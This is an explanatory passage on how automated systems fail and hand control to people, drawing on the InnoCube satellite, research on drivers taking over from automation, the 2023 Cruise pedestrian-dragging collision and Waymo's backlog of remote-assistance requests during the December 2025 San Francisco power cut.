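Physical checks don't require examples of the unfamiliar situation. If a motor receives a command to turn and its wheel doesn't move, something is wrong, whatever the cause. On the InnoCube satellite, engineers compared the commands with the wheel speeds and the satellite's orientation. They found start-up delays of up to about 20 seconds and could distinguish these from measurement errors. These checks can find only faults that affect the quantities they compare, so they can't detect a payoff missing from the reward function.

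### Handing over to a person

Designers often plan to hand control to a person when the machine can't handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they didn't know how to automate. The operator loses practice because the machine does the routine work, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. People are also bad at watching a display that rarely changes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on operator training.

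Drivers also need time to take over. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. These weren't emergencies, and people respond faster under pressure. But drivers who were reading a magazine took longer and varied more, so a warning time based on the average driver would be too short for many people.

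People may also sensibly decide not to pay attention, as in the model of limited attention by Agrawal and colleagues. A person in this model has formal authority, the right to overrule the machine, but the machine has real authority if nobody checks its decisions. Suppose a supervisor is responsible for ten kinds of decision, five with hidden costs of 100 each and five with hidden costs of 20 each. Watching all ten catches 40 percent of the hidden costs and saves 240. Watching only the five expensive kinds catches 80 percent of their hidden costs and saves 400. The supervisor should therefore leave the other five to the machine, even though watching them would also catch some hidden costs.

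In the same model, if high-stakes decisions become more common, supervisors should watch fewer kinds of decisions so that they can judge those better. This advice depends on supervisors already knowing where the stakes are high, but an unforeseen hazard may turn up in one of the kinds they stopped watching.

### The Cruise collision

A fallback is also fixed in advance, and it can be wrong for the situation. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company designed its driverless taxis to respond to many collisions by pulling over out of traffic and to others by staying where they were. The software chose between the two based on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

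On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before it reached her and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. An analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired, judged that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided this impact either (Cruise, 2024).

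The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The software had classified the collision as a side impact. Just before impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software didn't recognise this. It moved the taxi on, although one camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs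 the whole time.

Better recognition of pedestrians wouldn't have prevented this, because the software already treated everything except vehicles as a pedestrian when it chose its response. A check on wheel rotation finally stopped the taxi. About four seconds after it started moving again, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from the other wheels' that the software registered a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop.

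Pulling over is often sensible, since a stationary car blocks traffic and may be hit. But suppose that moving with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for no reason. By the threshold formula for the emergency brake, the taxi should then stay still unless it is more than 99.9 percent certain that nobody is underneath. It couldn't be that certain after detecting a leg, even briefly.

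Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Engineers could have learned very little about this fault from a clean record over that distance.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise stopped all its driverless operations two days later. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi still. The suspension was also about what Cruise had told regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its owner, General Motors, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In their first meetings with state and federal regulators, Cruise's representatives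 didn't mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

### The San Francisco power cut

The Cruise software chose the wrong fallback for one car. Waymo's fallback of asking a person for help worked for individual cars, but on 20 December 2025 too many cars needed help at once. A power cut that day affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer.

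Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to the congestion. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

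Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. That is plausible, but the filing doesn't give the number of stops at dark junctions, the number of requests or the time cars waited for an answer. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted. Waymo's figures are consistent with its explanation, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the disruption the backlog caused.

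Emergency services also had trouble. First responders moved two cars by hand, according to Waymo's filing. At a hearing reported in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department said her dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes. A Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

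A service with enough staff for normal conditions can still be overwhelmed in a rare situation. As an invented example, suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, and 20 assistants take 30 seconds over each request. The cars send 8 requests a minute and the assistants can answer 40, so hardly any car waits. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once every 16 minutes, the 800 cars start sending 50 requests a minute and a queue forms. Stuck cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when about 160 cars are stuck and the other 640 send 40 requests a minute. Each car that asks for help then waits about four minutes.

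The spare capacity was enough as long as the cars needed help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes them all need help at once. Some of the driverless taxis were also blocking each other, according to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

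The harm from waiting also changed. Suppose going ahead without confirmation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake that does 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1 unit. The car should ask if an answer takes a few seconds and waiting does 0.1 units of harm, but it should go if the answer takes ten minutes and the car is blocking a junction, where waiting may do 5 units. Waymo's cars waited in both cases. A power cut can also make crossing more dangerous, because other drivers behave less predictably, so removing the confirmations might not have been safe either.

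Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that its staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information and reduces requests. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo and city officials agreed the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

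Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An alert about dark traffic lights would address only some of an earthquake's effects, which could also include blocked roads and lost mobile connections between the cars and their remote assistants. Without those connections, extra staff couldn't answer the cars' requests.
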